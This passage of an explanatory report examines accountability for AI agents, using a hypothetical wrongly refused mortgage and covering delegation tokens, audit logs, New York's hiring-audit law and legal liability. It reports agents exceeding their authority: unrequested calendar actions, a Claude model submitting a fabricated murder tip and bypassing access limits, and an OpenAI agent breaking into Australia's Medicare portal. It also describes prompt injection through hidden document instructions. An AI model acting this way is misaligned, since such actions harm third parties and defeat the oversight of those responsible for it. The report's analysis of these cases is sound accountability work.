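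These are proposals, and their value depends on other companies adopting them. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it. Someone also has to check the claims on an agent's card. The paper cites TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. One study found that the websites TrustARC certified were less trustworthy than others. A card stating that a loan agent had passed a fairness audit could similarly mislead a bank if nobody had checked the claim.

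### Signing over authority

An identifier shows which agent acted, but not whether anyone allowed it to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three digital documents, called tokens, based on the technology that lets people use one account to sign in to many websites. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The third, the delegation token, states what the user allows the agent to do and for how long. The user signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the user signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

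At the bank, the loan officer could sign a delegation token for Ms Marsh's application. Until 5 p.m., the token might allow the agent to read her documents, fetch her credit file and draft a memo, but not to send letters or open anyone else's file. The credit database would check the token before returning any data.

These limits are harder to write than to sign. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that software can't enforce a goal, such as an officer's instruction to "assess this application". The software needs an explicit list of permitted operations, files and recipients, with a time limit. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's words into formal rules for the user to approve. They left testing the translation to later work and acknowledge that users can miss errors in it. Frequent approval requests also cause "prompt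 fatigue", in which people approve without reading.

Permissions can also become outdated during a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a message still waiting to go out after someone has withdrawn approval for it. If Ms Marsh withdrew her application at noon, the agent shouldn't be able to open her credit file at three, so the bank needs a way to cancel the token early.

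Even a perfect delegation token wouldn't have prevented her refusal. The result was wrong, but every step was authorised, since the officer was entitled to start the agent and the agent was entitled to read the file.

### Permissions that shrink at each hand-over

An agent that passes part of a job to another agent must also pass on some authority. If a loan agent passes on all of it, an agent that only needs to fetch a credit file could also rewrite the memo. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, built tokens whose authority can only narrow. Whoever starts the task signs a first block, which sets the permitted actions, the budget, the expiry time and the maximum number of hand-overs. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with the next agent's name, its purpose and its permissions. If a block widens the permissions, the token fails verification. The last agent can add a fingerprint of the result,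 a short code that changes if the result does.

Prakash tried 600 attacks of six kinds, and the system rejected them all. With several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the checks added 2.35 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of the total time. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) reports that a different prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks in a simulated healthcare reimbursement process with four parties. The remaining attack showed that the prototype authenticated requests without checking whether authority had narrowed from one agent to the next. Tests like these cover only the attacks that somebody thought of, so Zhou and Zhang recommend also examining which unauthorised actions remain possible, even if no agent took them during the test.

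Ordinary practice lags behind these prototypes. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that offered tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. None had authentication. MCP now has an optional authorisation system, but Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that neither MCP nor Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents, carries the original limits on authority from one agent to the next. *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers a delegation from beginning to end.

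Darapaneni and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how much shrinking permissions could help. A task passes through *k* hand-overs. At each one, there is a chance *ε* that the request exceeds the sender's authority, perhaps because an agent misread the goal or followed an instruction hidden in a document. Shrinking permissions block such a request with probability *d*, and a separate check on the final action blocks it with probability *q*. The chance that the final action falls outside the original authority is *P*₁ with neither safeguard, *P*₂ with shrinking permissions, and *P*₃ with both:

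$$P_1 = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^k, \qquad P_2 = 1-[1-\varepsilon(1-d)]^k, \qquad P_3 = (1-q)\,P_2.$$

With *ε* = 8%, *d* = 95% and *q* = 90%, the formulas give:

| Hand-overs | Neither safeguard | Shrinking permissions | Shrinking permissions and final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 0.40% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 22.1% | 1.20% | 0.12% |
| 8 | 48.7% | 3.16% | 0.32% |

These figures come from a model in which Darapaneni and colleagues chose the three probabilities for illustration. They also simulated 20,000 tasks for each chain length, and the results came within 0.41 percentage points of the formulas. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about how often real agents exceed their authority.

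The model also assumes that excessive requests arise independently, as accidents might. If an applicant uploads a document with a hidden instruction that makes every agent request too much, *ε* is 100%. Over eight hand-overs, the chance of an unauthorised action is then 33.7% with shrinking permissions and 3.4% with the final check as well. The safeguards still help, but much less than in the table.

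Neither safeguard affects drift from the goal. A bank might ask for a fair assessment of whether someone can repay a loan, and by the fifth agent the task might have become finding a reason to refuse, even if each agent read only the files it was allowed to read. In the model, the chance of drift is 34% after eight hand-overs, or about 5% per hand-over, so limiting the chain to three hand-overs would reduce it to about 14%.

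In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), ten models each attempted a scheduling task four times, and 19 of the 40 runs included at least one action beyond what the user had authorised. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished the task, then sent calendar invitations and saved a summary because the scheduling software's replies had marked these steps as recommended or not yet done. It listed both actions in its final report.

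The share of such runs, 47.5%, is close to the model's 48.7% only by coincidence, because the task had no eight-step chain and the researchers had added tools to encourage extra actions. A permission that excluded calendar invitations would have stopped the agent from sending them, but someone would have had to think of excluding them beforehand.

### Evidence before an irreversible act

Permissions determine what an agent may do, but not whether the facts justify doing it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes taking away the agent's power to carry out certain high-risk actions itself. Instead, the agent declares what it intends to do and receives a random identifier and a list of the evidence required. It then collects a signed statement from an independent source for each requirement. Every statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't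 reuse old evidence or evidence from another case. A central program checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If anything is missing, the action doesn't go ahead.

In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent seeking to prescribe a controlled drug needs statements from the patient's record system, a drug-interaction service and the register of licences. The program can then carry out the action or give the agent a permit for that action alone, and it records the decision with the evidence.

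A bank could apply this procedure to refusal letters. The credit database would sign a statement of Ms Marsh's debts, with the date of each entry, and the bank that holds her current account would sign a list of her recent payments. If the rule blocked refusals when the two disagreed, her letter would not go out and an officer would have to review the conflict. But if the rule required only a valid signature from the credit database, she would get the same wrong refusal, because the signature would prove only that the database had supplied the figure.

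Salfeld-Nebgen recognises this limitation. A signature proves who made a statement, not that the statement is true, and the program enforces whatever rule the organisation wrote, sensible or not. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through a series of permitted actions. Blocking an action because one statement is missing can also harm an applicant who needs a quick decision. So far the design has a proof-of-concept implementation but no published trial in a hospital or bank.

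### What an investigator could establish

Anyone reviewing a decision afterwards has to be able to connect these signatures and permissions. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record that follows a decision from its source data to its effects, with an extra entry for every hand-over between agents. In their example, a public office uses agents to handle complaints, and an attachment to one complaint contains an instruction to pay a refund of 5,000 rupees. The hand-over entry shows that one agent asked for the next agent to be given the power to pay refunds, and that the system refused because the first agent had never held that power. It also shows that the instruction came from a retrieved document, so an investigator could see that no official had asked for the refund.

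For Ms Marsh's application, suppose the bank uses the original loan agent, with its instruction to prefer the credit file, and that this agent passes the credit search to a second agent. A full set of records might look like this:

| Event | Who signs | What the record contains | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Marsh applies | Ms Marsh | Her consent to a credit search; fingerprints of her bank statements | The bank had the statements before it decided |
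| The officer starts the agent | Officer | Permission to read this application and draft a memo until 5 p.m. | Who authorised the agent, and to do what |
| The loan agent delegates the search | Loan agent | Permission to read one credit file | The second agent had no authority to do anything else |
| The database replies | Tool provider | The file it supplied, with the date of each entry | The car loan entry was out of date when it reached the bank |
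| The agent drafts the memo | Application developer, for the instructions | Versions of the model and instructions; the debts counted and their sources | The rule about credit files was in force, and who approved it |
| The officer confirms | Officer | The memo as the officer saw it; which documents the officer opened | The memo didn't mention the conflict |
| The letter goes out | Bank's mail system | The letter and the approval behind it | The refusal matched what the officer had approved |

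With these records, an investigator could tell whether the mistake began with the database, the instructions or the model. A person would still have to judge whether the instructions were careless.

Each record has to be detailed. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that an investigator can't reconstruct a database call from a log that omits the query and the reply. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) adds that an agent's explanation is evidence only of what the agent said. If the agent's memo cites "document 3", the investigator also needs a record of which file was numbered 3 at the time.

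Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes two kinds of approval. A confirmation is something like a click that the agent's own software records, while a grant is a permission that a separate server issues for a specific action. An officer's click might show only that someone using the officer's account pressed a button. A grant could name Ms Marsh, the decision and the exact version of the memo, but neither kind of approval would show what the officer understood.

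In LAAF, Chaturvedi and colleagues arrange each party's records into four layers: the model, the application built on it, human review, and governance. The bank shares responsibility for the application layer with the application developer, and for the review layer with the officer, who needs the power to overrule the agent. The bank alone is responsible for the governance layer, which covers audits, investigations and complaints. Because every layer has a named party, Ms Marsh could find out who approved the rule about credit files.

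The link between the bank and the model developer is weaker. The bank can order its own staff to act, but if the developer won't cooperate, the bank can only choose another model or rely on its contract and the law. Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability breaks down most often at this boundary. For instance, if the developer updated the model without telling the bank, the bank's record of which version made a decision could be wrong.

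LAAF also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, which would be impossible if an agent sent its own letters. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that agents would need approval before acting and a way to undo their actions, but leave that extension to future work. Nobody has validated the framework in practice. A proper test would measure whether investigators can reconstruct decisions, whether human review changes any outputs, and whether incidents lead to lasting changes, but researchers don't yet have the instruments to do this.

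### Logs in the hands of the accused

The bank would keep most of these records on its own computers, and it might be the party at fault. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain that also used a secret key. In 500 trials, the researchers altered, deleted, reordered and forged entries, and the system detected every change. But the simulated attacker didn't know the key, and a bank that held both the log and the key could rewrite the whole chain.

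A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao reports an experiment from *Hearsay* (2026) in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the logs an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over those logs caught none of them, while a separate ledger outside the software caught all 28. The ledger recorded every request to the model and every reply, and an automatic comparison found entries that appeared in only one of the two records. The comparison mattered because people who only read the ledger answered questions about the run no better than before.

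Zhao also proves that a log kept only by the accused can never fully clear them. Suppose the bank's log for March shows 20 refusal letters, each with an officer's approval. The agent may have sent only those 20, or it may have sent a 21st without approval and left it out of the log. The log would be the same either way, so an auditor can't use it alone to confirm the bank's claim that officers approved every refusal. The auditor needs a second record from a source the agent and its operators don't control, such as the mail system. One unapproved letter in that record would disprove the claim, provided the list of approvals was complete. To confirm the claim, the auditor would have to match every letter with an approval.

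Zhao allows another team in the same company to keep the second record. That may satisfy a manager who suspects the lending department, but Ms Marsh has less reason to trust it because both teams work for the bank. She would have more reason to trust a record kept by an outside company or the credit database.

### Privacy and cost

A record complete enough to explain the refusal would contain Ms Marsh's bank statements and perhaps a minute-by-minute account of the officer's work. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of what people now do for themselves, information about agents becomes information about their users, which governments and companies could abuse for surveillance. South and colleagues identify a similar risk in their own design, where the company that runs the sign-in system could track a person's agents across services. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that less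 anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

Organisations can reduce these risks by recording less. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) groups all actions under one delegation number and looks for new kinds of access that nobody approved, without reading any prompts or documents. This could show that a loan agent had opened the wrong person's file, but not that it had counted a debt Ms Marsh no longer owed, because every type of action in her case was normal. As a compromise, the bank could keep the documents and an outside party could keep only their digital fingerprints. The outside party would learn nothing about her spending, and the bank couldn't later replace a document without detection.

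Storing signed permissions costs little. Prakash's tokens grow by at most 380 bytes per hand-over, so a bank with 20,000 applications and eight hand-overs for each would need at most about 61 megabytes. Staff time costs more, because employees have to write the permissions, look after the keys, investigate alerts and persuade other companies to sign their data. TD can design the records it wants because it built its own agent, but a community bank that buys an agent has to accept whatever its supplier records. Such a bank is also unlikely to persuade a national credit database to change its replies.

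For organisations with few resources, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests starting with measures that work even if nobody else adopts them, such as human oversight and ways to undo an agent's actions. A small bank could hold every refusal letter for a day while a second officer compares the debts in the memo with the applicant's bank statements. This would take some staff time, but the bank could do it without cooperation from the credit database's operator or the model developer.

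## What audits and incident reports show about systems in use

Most public evidence about systems in use comes from audits, in which someone checks a system against a standard, and from incident reports, which describe failures that someone happened to notice.

A bank's own staff can carry out an internal audit of its loan agent. They can open Ms Marsh's file and find the instruction about credit files, but they report to managers who may not want bad news. An outside firm or research group carries out an external audit. An auditor hired by the bank may see as much as the staff do, but depends on the bank for its fee. Researchers who test a model without permission, as Gao and colleagues did with invented job applicants, can ask what they like but see only the model's answers. When the law requires an audit, the company may also have to publish the results.

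### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the main field test of mandatory bias audits. Its central rule, quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool for employment decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

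*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that the auditor must be independent and calculate an impact ratio for each race and gender category. This is the same calculation as the four-fifths ratio, but the law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a lawsuit.

These audits can use real applicants' records, so they can detect disparities that a paired audit misses, such as those caused by proxies. They can't show whether the applicants in each group were equally qualified. They also don't cover age, so a tool could pass while rejecting older applicants, the group that post-training put at a disadvantage in Bone and colleagues' experiment.

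Many tools score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these tools, the city's rules base the impact ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above it. The impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 50 applicants, 35 of whom are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 15/35, or 0.43.

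The rules also allow auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool. If one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. If the tool's other customers select 450 of 900 men and 430 of 900 women, the pooled ratio is 0.92, which hides the disparity from the first employer's applicants.

Much also depends on the auditor, who decides how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report problems with how reliable the data is and which demographic groups the audits include. They work for Eticas, a company that developed software for these audits, so they have an interest in better auditing rules. They have also read many of the published audits.

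### Looking for the audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Only 18 of the 391 employers published an audit, but that doesn't mean the other 95% or so broke the law, because an employer that doesn't use a covered tool has nothing to publish. The compliance rate would be 100% if only those 18 used one, and 6% if 300 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because one can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer needed one.

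Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules apply to a tool only if it replaces human judgement or carries more weight than any other factor, so an employer can argue that its recruiters make the real decisions. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people made every final choice themselves but still mostly followed severely biased recommendations, which is a reason to doubt that argument.

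This discretion also makes the published results look better than they should. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the audits reported ratios above the warning level of 0.8. Suppose 100 employers use screening tools and 20 discover ratios below 0.8. If those 20 decide the law doesn't apply to them, no published audit will show a ratio below 0.8.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can ask employers questions that a student can't, but it made little use of this power. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a critical audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one. An employer could still dispute a potential violation by arguing that the law didn't cover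 its tool.

The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Applicants in those cases often don't know that a tool screened them and so have no reason to complain, which means a regulator that waits for complaints will miss the employers that disclose the least.

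The department has since promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city has also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which requires research into how automated employment tools affect employees. Applicants can't tell from either step whether more employers now audit their tools. Researchers could find out by repeating the students' search and comparing the results with a list of employers that use such tools.

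### What agent developers disclose

Public information about agents is also thin. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, covering what was public by the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on these topics.

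| What the researchers looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| A safety document for the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |

The last row is important because a bank that read only the model developer's test results would learn nothing about the loan agent's instruction on credit files.

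Disclosure was worst for enterprise agents, which businesses set up for their own workflows. For these agents, 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. An outside company had tested the security of one enterprise product, HubSpot's Breeze, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results. Staufer and colleagues describe an enterprise agent as a joint product of the platform, which can't anticipate every use, and the business customer, which can't inspect the model.

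The researchers used only public information and did not test the agents themselves, so a developer with an empty entry may still have tested its agent. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The Index leaves out specialised agents and systems that companies use internally. A mortgage agent like TD's would be left out for both reasons, so the public may know even less about the agents that decide people's loans.

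### Auditing a changing chain

Developers revise language models without fixed schedules, whereas an annual audit suits a product that stays the same for a year. Several companies may also contribute to one decision. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) therefore propose three changes to an accountability framework that they and others published in 2021.

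They would first move the focus from the company that builds an application to the whole supply chain. Each company would document and guarantee its own contribution, outside auditors would test those guarantees, and contracts would let customers rely on them. They would also put more weight on monitoring results once a system is in use, because systems that do well in tests can behave unpredictably there. They would hold users accountable for misuse, such as getting around a model's safeguards.

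In the proposal's hypothetical example, a government agency buys a system to find security threats in public communications. Staff later begin using it to monitor the wider population, and some discover prompts that make it infer people's political affiliations. An audit of the original product might miss both problems. Under the proposal, the platform company could notice the unusual pattern of use, and the model developer would already have documented the risk of sensitive inferences.

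For a bank, monitoring results is probably the most useful of these ideas. Audits of the model and the database's security would have found nothing wrong with Ms Marsh's refusal. The bank could have discovered the problem with the credit files by tracking how often refused applicants later proved that a listed debt was closed. The other two ideas depend more on people's willingness to cooperate. A database company has little reason to guarantee that its closing dates are current if banks will buy the data anyway.

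User accountability has the same weakness as Burgess's Downstream Principle if users can't inspect what they are accepting. Percy and d'Avila Garcez say they don't want to shift blame from developers, and they criticise making people responsible for a system they can't meaningfully control. They compare finding errors in an AI's polished prose to spotting discoloured pixels in a photograph. But they also suggest holding sufficiently autonomous agents accountable in much the same way as other users, which is hard to understand because an agent has no money or job to lose.

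The proposal is a framework with an imagined example, so there is no evidence yet that it works better than yearly audits. Percy and d'Avila Garcez say it would need credible tests, shared information and institutions able to act on monitoring results. In two incidents from the summer of 2026, the companies involved had detailed logs and plenty of technical skill but still took weeks to discover what their own agents had done.

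### A false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells, by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. The model submitted a made-up eyewitness account of a real killing through the site's form, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

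Nobody noticed Claude's false tip when it was submitted. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

Anthropic acknowledged that its model had sent the tip. Anthropic had trained the model and set up the test, so there was no problem of many hands. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers several kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

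The company judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal. That seems accurate, but in Philadelphia the impact was minimal partly because a spam filter caught the tip. A detective who had received it might have spent days investigating or questioned an innocent person. The police responded that such cases involve grieving families and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information.

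*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Cutting access is more dependable than retraining because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. But a bank can't cut off all of a loan agent's access, since the agent has to fetch credit files.

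The instruction not to submit anything destructive was a weak safeguard because it did not clearly cover an invented tip, which deletes nothing and breaks no website. A more specific prohibition might have worked better, as it did for Köbis and colleagues, but few engineers would have thought to forbid false murder tips. Software that let the model fill in forms but not send them would have stopped the false tip without anyone having to predict its contents.

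### The Medicare portal

A month earlier, an AI agent at OpenAI had broken into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

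The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, created a small test file, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information.

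OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, in an email to the agency's public address for reporting security flaws. Staff there first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

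Officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public. He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

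In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. It promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should detect and disclose such incidents. The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and set up an inquiry. Albanese said the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies hadn't detected the breach.

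It is fair to question the portal's security, which the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared to a fence that wasn't particularly high. But weak security doesn't excuse a break-in, and OpenAI had chosen to give an agent with reduced safeguards access to the internet. Simpson and Müller's argument about who assigned the task applies here because someone at OpenAI decided how to run the agent, even though nobody there asked for a break-in.

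### Eighty days

The two incidents took almost the same time to reach the organisations affected:

| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 18 July | 19 June |
| Company discovers it | 28 September, after 72 days | By 12 August, after at most 54 days |
| Company sends notice | 7 October, 9 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days later |
| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

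Both companies had the evidence in their own records for weeks before they found it, so better logs would have made little difference to that part of the delay. The police and Services Australia had records too, but nothing had prompted them to look. An agent identifier attached to each request might have helped, because a website could then have flagged submissions from an AI. Only seven of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' Index had stable, published technical details that would let a website recognise them.

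Australia's government was also a far more powerful forum than most people affected by an agent. It could demand a briefing, criticise the company publicly and threaten charges. These powers meet every part of Bovens's definition of accountability. An applicant like Ms Marsh can't contact Sam Altman directly. An 81-day delay did little harm when the tip was sitting unread in a spam folder, but someone wrongly refused a mortgage would probably lose the house in that time.

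### A patient without a log

Both incidents happened during the companies' own work, and neither is known to have harmed a particular person. Well-documented cases that connect a language model's output to an injury or a refused application are much harder to find. One comes from medicine, though it involved a chatbot giving advice rather than an agent taking action.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital with paranoia and then developed hallucinations, and his doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning.

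The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide without a specific health warning. But the man might have asked a different question, or misapplied an answer about cleaning products. The doctors could treat the poisoning without the log, but nobody could fairly divide responsibility between him and OpenAI without seeing what he asked and how ChatGPT answered.

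### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

A list of incidents contains only those that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Companies have reasons to leave out embarrassing cases, and sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Even basic facts can be unreliable. In the ABC News story, Albanese dates the Medicare breach to 18 July, a month later than the date in the documents released to parliament.

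The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how it searches. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic says it first searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a fourth case, and Anthropic found the records containing it only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, which is a good argument for external audits.

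The company then widened its search to about 481 million records. Simple software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Because a Claude model was looking for misconduct by Claude models, a blind spot they share could both contribute to misconduct and keep the search from finding it.

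Incidents like these are also hard to turn into a rate. Three cases in 141,000 records is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is over 2,000 times lower, mostly because the wider search included huge numbers of records in which Claude had no chance to break into anything. Neither rate measures how often an agent in a bank or hospital would misbehave. Calculating that requires knowing how many times such agents had the opportunity, and there is no public count.

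Counts of published incidents can make the more careful company look worse. Suppose two companies each run 100,000 tasks. At the first, 1,000 go wrong, but it finds only 20 of them and publishes 10. At the second, 100 go wrong, and it finds 40 and publishes them all. The second company has a tenth of the failures but four times as many published incidents. Ranking the companies by published incidents would favor the first because it found and published a smaller share of its failures.

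People affected by an agent's mistake can't report it as such if they don't know that an agent was involved. The Philadelphia police and Services Australia knew only because the companies told them. Ms Marsh's letter mentioned excessive debt but not an agent or a credit file, so she might reasonably blame the loan officer or herself. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents wouldn't help much if the company, too, thought the refusal was correct.

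A bank can measure its own error rate without waiting for anyone to notice a mistake. It could draw 400 refusals at random and have experienced underwriters redo each one from the original documents. If eight were wrong, the error rate would be about 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 4%. A larger sample would let the bank compare error rates between ethnic groups, if it could lawfully obtain data on ethnicity. Ms Marsh's refusal would be as likely to be selected as any other, whether or not she had complained.

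## What courts have decided about who answers

Suppose the bank finds Ms Marsh's file in its sample of refusals and admits the error, and she sues because she lost the house. She has to choose a defendant and a legal claim, and each claim requires different proof. Courts have decided hardly any disputes about LLM agents in sensitive domains, so she would have to rely on cases about older software and on rules judges developed for human workers. The rules described here are mainly American and Canadian, and their details vary by state and province.

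### Why she can't sue the agent

Engineers use the word "agent" for software, but in law an agent is a person or company that agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. Software can't agree to anything or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that judges often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The company that supplies the program can be a legal agent, because a company can agree to do part of a customer's job.

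An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' wrongs at work, so the bank has to pay if Ms Marsh proves that the loan officer was careless. She needs no evidence about anyone else there. But if the bank replaces the officer with an agent that sends its own refusals, there is no careless employee, and she has to prove that the bank itself was at fault. The bank usually isn't liable for carelessness by an independent contractor such as the software company, though there are exceptions.

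### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's answer by treating the chatbot as separate from the company. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a refund.

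Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had proved every element of negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

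Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers understood the airline to be saying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the website and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. A California statute, AB 316, has since barred a similar defence. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

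The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms that it never produced. It isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI at all, as the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out. Moffatt consulted the chatbot weeks before ChatGPT was released, and it only gave information, so it was almost certainly not an LLM agent. The chatbot's supplier, if there was one, wasn't a party to the case.

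### Carelessness and its price

Ms Marsh didn't act on false advice, so she would bring an ordinary negligence claim. She would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused her loss. To decide whether someone was careless, American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < P L,$$

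where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose outdated credit entries cause one wrong refusal per 1,000 applications, and each costs the applicant $5,000 on average. The expected loss is $5 per application. If comparing the credit file with the bank statements costs $2 per application, omitting the check is careless. If it costs $8, omitting it isn't careless by this test, although Ms Marsh has lost just as much.

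Under the formula, a known error rate is legally relevant even when nobody could predict which file would go wrong. The formula also suggests that the software company is the better defendant, because it could have prevented the error most cheaply by writing the check once for all its customers, perhaps for a few cents per file. But the company may be the hardest party for Ms Marsh to sue, because she has no contract with it and courts in many places won't award a stranger damages in negligence for purely financial loss.

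She would also have to show that she would have got the loan without the careless act. If that act was the instruction to prefer the credit file, the bank could show this by rerunning her application without the instruction. If the model had missed the conflict for no apparent reason, she would need test records from the software company and perhaps from the model developer, and an expert to interpret them.

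### A defective product

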